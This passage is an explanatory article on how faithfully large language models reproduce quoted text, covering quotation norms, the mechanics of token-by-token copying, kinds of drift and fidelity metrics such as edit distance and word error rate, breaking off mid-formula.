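# How faithfully large language models reproduce quoted text, and how their quotations drift from the source

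## What is a verbatim quotation, and how does a language model produce one?

A verbatim quotation repeats a passage of speech or writing word for word, usually in quotation marks. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce many of them. People want the exact original text when they ask a model to pull the termination clause out of a contract, or to find the sentence in a medical paper that gives the number of patients. Programmers likewise want an access key copied character for character when they ask for code that contains one from their own files.

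The model writes the passage again, one small unit of text at a time, rather than fetching the characters from the source. The new text usually matches the old, but sometimes a comma goes missing, "isn't" becomes "is not", or the quotation runs past the sentence the user wanted. Verbatim fidelity is the degree to which a model's quotation matches its source character for character. Drift is any difference between the two, from a changed comma to a changed meaning. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found frequent drift even when the models had the passage in their input.

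### What quotation marks promise

Journalists have the most explicit rules. Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, calls quotes "sacrosanct". A reporter may delete a redundant word or clause only if the sense stays the same. The AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, is about as strict. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation, it forbids altering a quotation, even to fix minor grammar, and lets writers cut a slip of the tongue only with an ellipsis and "extreme caution". National Geographic has a looser rule for pull quotes, which are lines lifted from an article and printed large. These should be exact, but an editor may drop words without marking the omission if the meaning stays the same.

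The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm and *The New Yorker* over quotations that did not match her tape recordings. In 1989 a federal appeals court sided with Malcolm, but many editors did not want the freedom to alter quotations that the ruling gave them. In *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* (1989), the *Los Angeles Times* quoted Bill Kovach, then head of the Nieman Foundation for Journalism, as saying that if quotes mean nothing, "you might as well eliminate the definition of a quotation mark".

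The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). In general, the Court wrote, quotation marks tell the reader that a passage "reproduces the speaker's words verbatim". But its legal standard was much looser than the stylebooks' rules. When a public figure sues for libel, an altered quotation counts as false only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. The Court rejected Masson's argument that any knowing change beyond grammar and syntax should count as falsity, partly because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said.

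One of the disputed passages shows how a small cut can do that. The Freud Archives had dismissed Masson, and Kurt Eissler of the archives wanted him to keep quiet about it. In Malcolm's version, Eissler calls silence "the honorable thing to do", and Masson immediately comments, "Well, he had the wrong man." On the tape, Eissler also tells Masson in between that he will save face, and that after a few years of humble silence the archives might take him back. The printed text omits this without marking the cut. Masson could be turning down a bargain in the full exchange, but in the shortened one he seems to be saying that he is not an honourable man.

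Writers have standard ways to mark changes to a quotation. An ellipsis (three dots) marks missing words. Square brackets enclose anything the quoting writer has added or changed, such as a name in place of "he". The Latin word "sic" ("thus"), usually in brackets, marks an error that was already in the source. The Court used two of these devices when it quoted California's libel statute: "[l]ibel is a false and unprivileged publication by writing . . . which exposes". The brackets show that the Court changed a capital letter to lowercase, and the dots mark an omission. A reader who sees the dots can look up what is missing, but drift in a model's quotation is usually unmarked, so the reader has no reason to check the source.

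Scholars use the same devices, and philosophers of language have an account of why the exact string matters to them. Ludwig and Ray (2018) argue in *Unity in the Variety of Quotation* that an expression in quotation marks refers to the expression between the marks. If so, a writer who changes one letter has referred to a different expression. Such a change would undermine a discussion of a manuscript's spelling, and it makes any quoted sentence harder to find by searching the source.

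### How people quote when they talk

People quote more loosely in conversation and seldom repeat the exact words. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990) that a person who quotes someone aloud is giving a demonstration, as when someone demonstrates a friend's limp. The speaker depicts some aspects of what the other person said, perhaps the tone or the gist, and leaves out or distorts the rest. Clark and Gerrig called such demonstrations "selective" and also "nonserious", since the speaker is not making the quoted statement in earnest. The linguist Philippe De Brabanter, who favours a theory of this kind, keeps both terms.

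How closely a quotation has to match the original depends on the occasion, and the linguistics article *Grammar Is a System That Characterizes Talk in Interaction* includes this in its formal treatment of quotation. A speaker may leave out the hesitations, or even quote in another language. Some everyday quotations could hardly be verbatim. Blackwell et al. (2015) recorded a speaker who said that the cows "were like, 'Mooo'", and another who quoted something that went "pop" seven times, though listeners presumably didn't take the number as exact.

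Experiments also suggest that speakers don't use direct speech to promise accuracy. *The use of direct and indirect speech across psychological distance* (Li, Dijkstra and Zwaan, 2022) describes a study by Wade and Clark (1993) in which people watched film segments and retold the story. Those told to be amusing used more direct speech than those told to be accurate. In the 2022 paper's own first experiment, with 100 participants, direct speech made up 55% of all reported speech when people imagined telling the story to a friend, and 36% when they imagined telling it to a stranger.

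Even people who try to quote exactly would find it hard, because they forget a sentence's exact wording soon after understanding it and remember the gist much longer. In *Deictic shift in the production of direct and indirect speech* (2023), Li, Dijkstra and Zwaan give the example of someone who read a news item a few days ago and remembers the accident, but not whether the sentence was "A man was hit by a car" or "A car hit a man". In their experiment, people read a four-sentence story, memorised its last sentence, and reported it moments later. Even then, 8.3% of the answers were wrong, either because the wording had changed or because the speaker had got a pronoun or similar word wrong when converting to indirect speech.

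Readers seem to pay more attention to exact wording when they read direct speech. Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013), in *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations*, found that people remembered the exact wording of a sentence better when they read it as direct speech. The effect was modest, but they found it again when they repeated the experiment with a second group of 188 people.

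Strict fidelity is a norm of writing, where the writer can go back and check the source. A language model that quotes an attached document seems to be in the same position, because the text is still available and the model does not have to rely on a fading memory of it. Fading memory therefore doesn't explain why the model's quotations drift, and the explanation starts with how a model generates text.

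### How a model writes a quotation

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is often a whole word, sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on all the text so far, which includes the source, the user's request and whatever the model has already written. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the highest-scoring token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token.

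Suppose a contract contains this sentence, and a user asks for it word for word:

*The fee isn't refundable.*

A model might split the contract's sentence "The fee isn't refundable." into seven tokens: "The", "fee", "isn", "'t", "refund", "able" and the full stop. (Models differ in how they split text, and the space before a word normally belongs to its token.) To reproduce the sentence, the model has to get all seven right in a row. After "The fee", the token "is" would also be grammatical. If the software picks it, the next token will very likely be "not", and the quotation will have "is not" where the contract has "isn't". The model may also write a straight apostrophe where the source has a curly one. After the full stop, the model still has to end the quotation. If the contract continues, the first word of the next sentence is also a likely choice.

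A copy command duplicates the stored numbers that represent the characters, without involving any of these choices. It would copy a misprint or a line of gibberish as accurately as correct text.

Copying by next-token choice works as well as it does because the source usually pushes the score of the correct token far above all the others. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call the source margin:

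source margin = score of the correct source token − highest score of any other token

If the correct token has only one rival and the software draws at random, a margin of 7 gives the correct token a probability of about 0.999, a margin of 2 gives it 0.88, and a margin of zero gives it 0.5. Always taking the highest-scoring token removes the randomness but doesn't guarantee a correct copy. If a rival scores higher, the software will write the rival, and it will normally repeat the mistake on a rerun.

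### Why small error rates add up

Say that a model gets each token right with probability 0.999, and that errors are independent of one another, so that a slip at one token makes a slip elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The chance that a quotation of 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words) is perfect is then

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. Nearly one quotation in five contains at least one error, although the model is right 999 times in a thousand. At 693 tokens the chance of a perfect copy falls to one half, and at 1,000 tokens to about 37%. To get 99% of the 200-token quotations perfect, the model could afford only about one wrong token in 20,000.

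Real errors cluster, though, so the assumption of independence is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues examined the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens had large margins, and the errors occurred where the margin was thin. In the middle of a passage, the typical mistake occurred when the correct token scored slightly below its strongest competitor. In overruns, the quotation should already have ended, but the next word of the source scored slightly above the alternatives. The risk of error is therefore concentrated in a few places in a passage. An odd spelling is plausibly one of them, because the model's language prior, its learned expectation of what text usually looks like, favours the ordinary form. One error can also lead to another, as "is" leads to "not", because the model chooses each new token based partly on those it has just written.

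At the same average error rate, fewer quotations contain errors when the errors cluster. Suppose a model produces 1,000 quotations of 200 tokens each and gets one token in a thousand wrong, making 200 errors. If the errors are independent, about 181 quotations contain at least one. If they come in groups of four, each within a single quotation, at most 50 quotations contain errors and at least 95% are perfect. The 82% figure shows how quickly tiny risks accumulate, but it could be a poor forecast for any particular model or document.

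### Quotation from context and quotation from memory

So far we have assumed that the model has the source. The text a model can read while it answers is its context, and reproducing a passage of that text is quotation from context. An uploaded contract is part of the context, and so is a web page that a search tool fetched, even if the user never saw it.

Quoting from memory is a different task, because the model saw the passage only in training and has no document to consult. Training on a huge collection of text adjusts the billions of numbers inside the network, and some passages affect those numbers enough for the model to regenerate them. If a user asks for the opening of a famous novel without attaching the text, the model quotes from memory unless it looks the book up first.

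A program can check a quotation from context immediately by comparing it with the source. To check a quotation from memory, somebody first has to find the source and perhaps decide which edition to use. Zhang and colleagues test only quotation from passages in the context, and treat the extraction of memorised text as a separate line of research. But context and memory can both affect the same quotation. If a user pastes in a well-known speech with a misprint, the text in the context differs from the usual wording in the model's memory, and a verbatim quotation has to keep the misprint.

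### An exact quotation can still mislead

A verbatim quotation can also fail to support the claim it accompanies. Suppose the contract had read "The fee isn't refundable after 1 June", and a model told a customer in May that no refund was possible, quoting "The fee isn't refundable". The quotation reproduces four consecutive words of the source exactly, but the claim is false. The Supreme Court made the same point about journalists in Masson's case, where it said that an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning even though the speaker used every word.

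An inexact quotation can also support a claim. If the contract has no such time limit, "The fee is not refundable" supports the claim but fails an exact match, the test that a quotation passes only if it equals the source in every character. The difference may not matter to a customer who wants to know about refunds, but it matters to a lawyer who has to reproduce the clause in a court filing, and to a programmer whose access key won't work if one character is wrong.

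## What kinds of changes do models make to quoted text?

Most drift falls into eight kinds, which run below roughly from least to most harmful. Every example in the table is constructed.

| Kind of drift | Source | Model's quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Typography | The “Service” runs 2026–2028. | The "Service" runs 2026-2028. |
| Spelling, capitals and regional variants | The Licence ends if the programme closes. | The license ends if the program closes. |
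| Contractions and abbreviations | Tenants don't pay U.S. tax. | Tenants do not pay US tax. |
| Word substitution | The supplier may replace faulty parts. | The supplier will replace faulty parts. |
| Unmarked omission or joining | Members may, with the board's consent, sell their shares. | Members may sell their shares. |
| Boundary error | We found no evidence that the drug is safe. | the drug is safe |
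| Paraphrase in quotation marks | Neither party is liable for delays caused by weather. | The parties are not responsible for weather delays. |
| Invention | The warranty lasts two years. | The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage. |

### How much harm does a change do?

Researchers who check academic papers against the sources they cite have graded errors by severity for decades. According to *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026), studies from 1987 and 1990 split quotation errors into major and minor ones, and a study from 2000 defined minor errors as those that barely affect the source's meaning. Later schemes had more grades, but the categories overlapped. This literature mostly covers papers that misreport a source's findings, rather than altered wording. Effect on meaning is still a sensible way to grade drift in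 models' quotations, though the grades are just as hard to separate.

The kind of change a model makes to a quotation is only a rough guide to how much harm it could do. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys et al., 2026), vets and veterinary students scored claims in answers to veterinary questions on a five-point scale, according to how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Drug doses, such as 2.5 mg/kg of methotrexate for dogs, belong at the top of the scale, and the statement that CKD stands for chronic kidney disease is at the bottom. If a model dropped the decimal point when quoting the methotrexate dose, and a vet followed the quotation, the dog would get ten times the intended amount. By contrast, a model could paraphrase a whole sentence about a study's statistical methods without harming any animal.

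People also disagree about harm. The annotators' agreement on this scale was only 0.451, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Typography, spelling and capitals

Some changes affect only formatting, such as a hyphen replacing a dash or one space replacing two, and few readers notice them. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can support clinical answers with exact quotations, and they accepted such differences. Their check converts curly quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, ignores capitals and extra spaces, and removes the guideline's reference markers and bullets. Kartáč and colleagues have a category for excerpts that differ from the source only in formatting, and found them in the output of all six models they tested.

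Typography matters more when a machine reads the text or when the layout carries part of the meaning. Curly quotation marks in code will stop many computer programs from running. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cleaned up their texts with a script that turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so 10¹⁶ becomes 1016. That was harmless for training software to detect AI-written abstracts, but in a quotation it would turn ten quadrillion into about a thousand.

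Changes to regional spelling are usually just as harmless. The British "programme" means the same as the American "program", although a historian or a linguist may care about the difference. A model that modernises the spelling of an old document while transcribing it removes evidence about the period. Names are the main exception. Britain has a Labour Party and Australia has a Labor Party, so dropping the "u" could make a quotation seem to be about the wrong country.

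Changing capitals can also change the meaning. Contracts often capitalise the terms they define, so "the Service" may mean a specific list of things, while "the service" could be any service. In physics, mW means milliwatts and MW means megawatts, which are a billion times larger. A check that ignores capitals would accept both changes.

### Contractions and abbreviations

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often models change contractions or abbreviations when they quote.

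The most direct evidence is a remark by McCammon (2025) in *TimeStampEval*. McCammon was building an automated podcast around clips of speeches in the U.S. Congress, with a language model picking quotations from the official record. McCammon writes that even when instructed to quote verbatim, a model may turn "will not" into "won't", or expand and shorten abbreviations, but doesn't report how often this happens. The paper's experiments measure whether a model can find where a given quotation occurs in a transcript, with artificially altered quotations in the harder cases. One example, which McCammon calls hypothetical, pairs "they're costing jobs here in the U.S." with "they are costing jobs here in the United States".

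In *CandorMD* (2026), a paper about software that trains clinicians to tell patients about medical errors, researchers used Claude to remove hesitations from transcripts while preserving the original language. One speaker's "we're going to do a complete review of the care that you received" became "We are going to do a complete review of your care". Claude expanded the contraction, although removing hesitations didn't require it. Cleaning a transcript gives a model more freedom to change the wording than quoting does, so this example is weak evidence of what Claude would do if told to quote.

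Expanding "don't" to "do not" leaves the meaning alone, though it can make a speaker sound stiffer or more emphatic. The risky contractions are the ambiguous ones. If a witness says "He'd put the money back", the witness may mean that he had already done it or that he would do it later. A model that expands "He'd" has to choose, and the reader never learns that there was a choice. Abbreviations have the same problem. On a drug chart, "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and the wrong expansion names a different drug. (Both examples are constructed.)

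### Word substitution

Here the documented examples are better. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, trained three fairly small open models to copy out a text while inserting tags around its claims and premises, the statements that support or attack a claim. The models had explicit instructions to leave the text unchanged. One of them, OPT, was given "We will do what we do best" and wrote "We will do what we did best". It changed "the least restrictive environment possible" to "the less restrictive environment possible", and "the other students in class" to "the other children in class". It also turned "She's been doing this for 30 years" into "She's been doing this job for 30 years". (The contraction survived.)

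Elguendouze and colleagues regard small changes in grammar and wording as preserving the meaning. That seems fair for "children", but less so for some of the other changes. "Did best" turns a boast about the present into one about the past. "Least restrictive environment" is a standard term in American special-education law, and a reader who sees "less restrictive" may not recognise it.

Models can make more kinds of errors when quoting inflected languages. *Investigating large language models for their competence in extracting grammatically sound sentences* (2024) describes an experiment in which models had to extract well-formed sentences from transcribed Polish speech. Models changed "I will call" to "I called" and "payments" to "a payment". Polish past-tense verbs also mark the speaker's gender, and a model changed the feminine *zajęłam* ("I occupied") to the masculine *zająłem*. A Polish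 reader would think that a man was speaking, but an English translation would hide the error. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these examples show what can happen rather than what current models usually do.

The meaning of a contract depends heavily on small function words. In the table's constructed example, "may" becomes "will", which turns the supplier's option into an obligation. "Shall" and "should", or "and" and "or", are just as easy to swap, and the consequences are just as serious.

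Models may also alter a dialect speaker's words by treating correct dialect as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes tests of six open models on African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. Given two possible continuations of the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", although only the second matches the line's dialect. The bias was strongest for sentence-level constructions such as "ain't nobody".

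The test is about continuing a text. Copying is a different task because the dialect words are already in the context for the model to follow. If the preference did carry over to copying, it could change a quotation's meaning as well as make the speaker's voice less distinctive. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works habitually. If a model "corrected" this to "he is working" (a constructed example), the quotation would mean that he is working right now.

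### Omissions, joined passages and wrong boundaries

Models also omit words without marking the cut, as Janet Malcolm did in the Masson interview. The smallest omissions only damage the grammar, as when OPT copied "do a better job" as "do better job". A missing "not" or "unless" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a missing condition can make a limited right look unlimited, as in the table's line about selling shares.

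The transcript in *CandorMD* has a subtler change. The speaker, acting out a conversation with a patient, began with "somebody gave you", then switched mid-sentence to "let's say we gave you a medication that we knew you were allergic to". Claude's cleaned version undoes the correction from "somebody" to "we" and keeps "somebody gave you the wrong medication". The printed version also omits the speaker's later admission that "we shouldn't have". Each cut looks like ordinary tidying, but together they remove the acceptance of responsibility that the speaker was demonstrating.

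A model can also skip a passage and run the sentences on either side together, as GPT-5 did in a case that McCammon documents. Each sentence is genuine, but the reader will assume that they were consecutive in the source. An ellipsis would mark the gap, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments occur in the source in the same order. But that rule doesn't test whether the missing words change the meaning. If they require the board's consent, "Members may … sell their shares" would still mislead a member who doesn't have it.

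In a boundary error, the quoted words are correct and in order, but the quotation starts or stops in the wrong place. Stopping early can cut off an exception. Starting late can be worse, as in the table, where "the drug is safe" appears word for word in a sentence that means nearly the opposite. A program that searches the source for the quotation will report a match, which is one reason to rank boundary errors above many changes that look more serious. Running on too long is usually harmless in an essay, but in a transcript the next sentence may belong to another speaker, and the quotation then attributes one person's words to another.

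McCammon's experiments offer indirect evidence that models have trouble identifying where a quotation starts and ends. Models had to give the start and end times of a quotation in a long transcript. They found the right passage but missed one end by exactly one sentence in about 5% of trials with one prompt layout and in 12 to 16% with another. Because the models returned times rather than text, these figures are weak evidence of how often a written quotation would run past the intended passage.

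### Paraphrase and invention

A paraphrase inside quotation marks misleads the reader about whose words these are, even when it reports the source's content accurately. In the table's example, "responsible" replaces "liable", and a lawyer might base an argument on a word that the contract doesn't use. The paraphrase also drops "caused by", so it is less clear which delays count. Paraphrase is also harder to spot than a single wrong word, because no part of the sentence looks out of place.

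Kartáč and colleagues took the excerpts in their veterinary answers that didn't match the source and had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort them into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. For most of the models, the mismatches were mainly formatting differences and paraphrases. The researchers checked the sorting by labelling 100 cases by hand, and Gemini's labels matched theirs in 89. But about one in six of the excerpts that Gemini labelled faithful paraphrases belonged in another category, so distinguishing a loose quotation from a false one is partly a matter of judgement.

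Invention adds content that the source lacks. Kartáč and colleagues count an excerpt as fabricated if any part of it is made up. In one example from the Polish experiment, a speaker said "I understand that...", broke off, and asked the other person to repeat something. The model should have dropped the false start, but it completed the sentence to say that the speaker understood the matter was about paying by card, which nothing in the speaker's words supports.

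An invented ending is especially dangerous when the rest of the quotation is exact. A customer who checks the first half of the table's warranty sentence will find it in the contract, and may not read on to discover that accidental damage isn't there. Other inventions are less serious. Elguendouze and colleagues classify OPT's "doing this job" as a hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up, but the extra word hardly alters the claim and does far less damage than changing "may" to "will".

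### Counts from an argument-tagging task

Elguendouze and colleagues also counted the changes. They used 402 persuasive essays from a website where students ask for feedback, and trained and tested each model five times. Software compared each output with its source and sorted the differences into six categories. The figures below are percentages of the tokens compared.

| Category | OPT (6.7 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Llama-3 (8 billion) |
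|---|---|---|---|
| Changed word form, such as tense or number | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Tokenisation artefacts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Word substitution | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Spelling variation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Insertion or deletion | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.37 |
| Other errors | 0.69 | 0.13 | 5.59 |

Overall, OPT altered 0.89% of the text and GPT-2 altered 0.23%. The reported figure for Llama-3 is 7.2%, although the paper's categories add up to 7.9%.

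Most of Llama-3's errors were generation failures rather than changes in wording. The model often had trouble writing well-formed tags, and a length limit occasionally cut its output short. A setting that stops a model from repeating a sequence of words also sometimes sent it into a loop. That setting is unsuitable for copying, because a faithful copy must include any repetition in the source.

Without the "other errors", the rates fall to about 0.2% for OPT, 0.1% for GPT-2 and 2.3% for Llama-3, which is still high for a quotation. The essays average about 330 words, so Llama-3's rates amount to roughly one substituted word and four or five insertions or deletions per essay. Llama-3, the newest and largest of the three models, copied least accurately, although it was the best at finding the arguments in these essays. The problems with the settings make it rash to conclude that better models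 copy worse.

The table probably understates harmful substitution. The software used WordNet, a database of related English words, to recognise substitutions. It therefore counted replacements with unrelated words, which are the most likely to change the meaning, as "other errors". The table has no separate category for contractions, capitals or punctuation, and the "other errors" varied a great deal between OPT's five runs.

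With only instructions and at most one worked example, the same models preserved between 13% and 60% of the essay text. After training, they preserved between 92% and 99.8%. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the experiment is more useful for documenting the kinds of changes models make than for predicting how often a current model makes them.

### Stylistic habits in rewritten abstracts

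A model's habits when it writes freely might suggest how its quotations would drift. Nakajima and Mizuno counted some of these habits after having 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Two people compared 40 of the original abstracts with rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, without knowing which model had written which, and noted recurring differences. A program then counted 14 of these. The table lists nine, with the number of rewrites out of 40 that differed from the original in the stated direction.

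| Change from the original | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| More hyphens | 30 | 5 |
| More en dashes (–) | 20 | 0 |
| More em dashes (—) | 13 | 0 |
| More double quotation marks | 5 | 1 |
| Fewer opening parentheses | 16 | 25 |
| "We" less often | 7 | 28 |
| "Our" more often | 8 | 21 |
| "Show", "shown" or "showed" less often | 14 | 15 |
| "Findings" more often | 13 | 14 |

GPT-5 adds hyphens and dashes, while Llama 4 Maverick tends to remove "we". Some of the dashes counted as additions may have been in the printed articles, because the database that supplied the original abstracts had replaced dashes with plain hyphens. That can't explain the difference between the models, because both worked from the same abstracts.

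The readers also noted changes in content. One rewrite used the abbreviation "MnSOD" without the full name given in the original, mitochondrial superoxide dismutase. Another spelled out "π → π*" as "pi to pi*". Two changes were more serious because they would misstate the result if they appeared inside quotation marks. One rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, and another narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians".

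But these models were rewriting abstracts, not quoting them. They reduced each abstract to a list of points, then expanded the list into a new abstract in response to a second prompt. That prompt didn't include the original text, so the models could not have copied its punctuation. A model that quotes from context has the original punctuation available at every step, and these counts don't show whether GPT-5 would still add hyphens in that case.

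## How is verbatim fidelity measured?

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for it, which gives a pass or a fail, or by counting the changes that would turn one text into the other. The two methods can disagree, and a researcher's choices in setting them up can move a reported rate by tens of percentage points. Take one constructed sentence and two attempts to quote it:

| | Text |
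|---|---|
| Source | We don't expect the U.S. to act before Jan. 5. |
| Output A | We do not expect the US to act before January 5. |
| Output B | We do expect the U.S. to act before Jan. 5. |

Output A expands a contraction, spells out a month and drops two full stops, but keeps the meaning. Output B drops only "n't", which reverses the meaning.

### Exact, normalised and elided match

A quotation passes an exact-match test if it appears in the source as one unbroken run of identical characters. The test doesn't distinguish harmless changes from those that make a quotation false, because both fail. It also passes quotations that start or end in the wrong place, such as "expect the U.S. to act before Jan. 5."

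Most researchers loosen the test a little. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where 14 models answered medical questions with quotations from guidelines, a quotation counts as verbatim if it passes an exact match or either of two looser tests. For the normalised match, a program cleans up both texts in the same way and then searches again:

normalised match = pass, if clean(quotation) occurs in clean(source)

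The cleaning removes differences in capitals, spacing, and the style of quotation marks and dashes. It also puts characters in a standard encoding, so that an "é" stored as one character matches an "e" stored with a separate accent. It deletes table markup and the guideline's reference markers and bullets, and closes any gap these deletions leave before a punctuation mark.

The elided match applies to quotations that contain an ellipsis. The quotation's fragments must appear in the cited section in the same order. The program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two fragments must remain.

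Outputs A and B fail these tests too, because the cleaning doesn't change contractions or abbreviations and neither output has an ellipsis. "We … expect the U.S. to act before Jan. 5." also fails, but only because "We" is too short to count. If the source had begun "Our analysts don't expect", then "Our analysts … expect the U.S. to act before Jan. 5." would pass.

### Edit distance and error rates

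Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the source and the first j characters of the quotation:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if the two characters at that point are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since emptying a text takes one deletion per character and building one from nothing takes one insertion per character. The last entry is the distance between the full texts.

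Output A is eight character edits from the source. Changing "don't" to "do not" takes two, inserting a space and replacing the apostrophe with "o". Changing "U.S." to "US" takes two more, and changing "Jan." to "January" takes four. Output B is only three edits from the source, because it turns "don't" into "do" by deleting "n", the apostrophe and "t".

Eight edits would be a lot in a sentence and very few in a chapter, so researchers usually divide by length. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested models that transcribe text from images of documents, and they used this version:

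edit distance similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

The source has 46 characters, Output A has 48 and Output B has 43. The similarity is therefore 1 − 8/48 ≈ 0.83 for Output A and 1 − 3/46 ≈ 0.93 for Output B.

Word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, counts whole words instead:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the source, here ten. Output A has three substitutions and one insertion, which gives 0.40. Output B has one substitution, which gives 0.10. The character error rate uses the same formula with characters in place of words, giving 8/46 ≈ 0.17 for Output A and 3/46 ≈ 0.07 for Output B. Lee, Ak and colleagues use it for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Both error rates can exceed 1 if a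 model adds enough text, whereas the similarity stays between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, normalised or elided match | fail | fail |
| Edit distance | 8 | 3 |
| Edit distance similarity | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Character error rate | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Word error rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Word error rate, ignoring capitals and punctuation | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Word error rate, with contractions and abbreviations also made uniform | 0 | 0.09 |
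| Meaning | kept | reversed |

### Similarity does not rank harm

Output B scores as the better quotation on all the unadjusted distance measures because they measure how much text changed, and adding or removing a three-letter word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

In real transcripts, too, a more serious error can have a lower word error rate. For *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians judged 298 speech-recognition errors in conversations between patients and doctors. One patient, asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, answered "Not throat", which the software transcribed as "not so". The word error rate was 0.12, but the clinicians rated the error as significant because a closing throat can be an emergency and the transcript no longer rules it out. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became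 "it's sitting fine actually". That error had a word error rate of 0.33 but no clinical impact.

Ellis and colleagues ran 28 automatic measures on these two cases. All 28 gave the dangerous transcript the better score, including the 12 that use neural networks to compare meaning rather than spelling. Across 278 of the errors, the correlation between word error rate and the clinicians' ratings was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation for any of the 28 measures was 0.42.

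On average, about half the words in these transcripts were wrong, so the correlations could differ for quotations with only one or two slips. Still, there is no reason to expect a similarity score to do better when the only change is a missing "not". The scores are useful for estimating how much correction a text needs or for finding the source of a loose quotation, but not for deciding which errors a person should look at first.

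### Normalisation and thresholds

The last two word error rates in the table show how much normalisation matters. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a study of live captioning, notes that word error rate counts differences that don't affect meaning as wrong words, so researchers often remove punctuation and capitalisation, and sometimes standardise abbreviations, contractions and written numbers. After all of these steps, Output A has no errors and Output B now correctly ranks as the worse quotation.

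But normalisation also hides the changes in Output A. A study that normalises contractions can't measure how often models expand them. That's sensible for a caption, but a lawyer who needs the exact clause would want to know about such changes. The safest practice is to report both the exact rate and the normalised rate, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues do. The gap can be large, with 24% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passing only after normalisation.

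It is also hard to write a complete set of normalisation rules. McCammon, who was matching quotations from the congressional record to audio transcripts, found that rules such as replacing "U.S." with "United States" soon become too numerous to maintain and still miss cases.

Fuzzy matching avoids writing the rules by accepting any quotation that is close enough. The result then depends on the threshold. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) accepts a passage if its edit distance from some stretch of the source, counted in tokens, is at most 15% of the passage's length and no more than ten tokens. If each word counts as a token, Output B passes with one edit in ten words, and Output A fails with four in eleven. The test accepts the quotation that reverses the meaning and rejects the one that keeps it. (The study uses the rule to locate passages in a source, which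 is a more forgiving purpose than certifying them as exact.)

*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether a research paper's ideas are new, uses a more lenient test. It compares fragments of a generated quotation with the source and counts a fragment as found if at least 60% of its tokens match. It treats the matched fragments as compact if neighbouring ones are at most 300 tokens apart, enough space for a couple of paragraphs.

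Allowing small differences from the source can greatly change a result. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely models are to reproduce books from memory. For one passage of the novel *Orlando*, the probability that Llama 2 70B would produce it exactly was 0.0007. With up to five edits allowed, the probability was 0.41, more than 500 times higher. Which figure to report depends on whether the question is about exact quotation or copying in general.

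The label on a threshold can also mislead. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, checked the quotations of three small models with a standard Python tool that computes

ratio = 2M ÷ T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. They call a quotation "exact" if the ratio is at least 0.8, "partial" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "inaccurate" below that. Compared with the source sentence alone, and before any normalisation, Output A scores 0.89 and Output B scores 0.97. Both would count as exact.

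The code has a more serious problem, because it compares the quotation with the whole passage rather than with the part quoted. If a quotation has q characters and the passage has p, then M can't be larger than q, so even a perfect quotation scores at most

2q ÷ (q + p)

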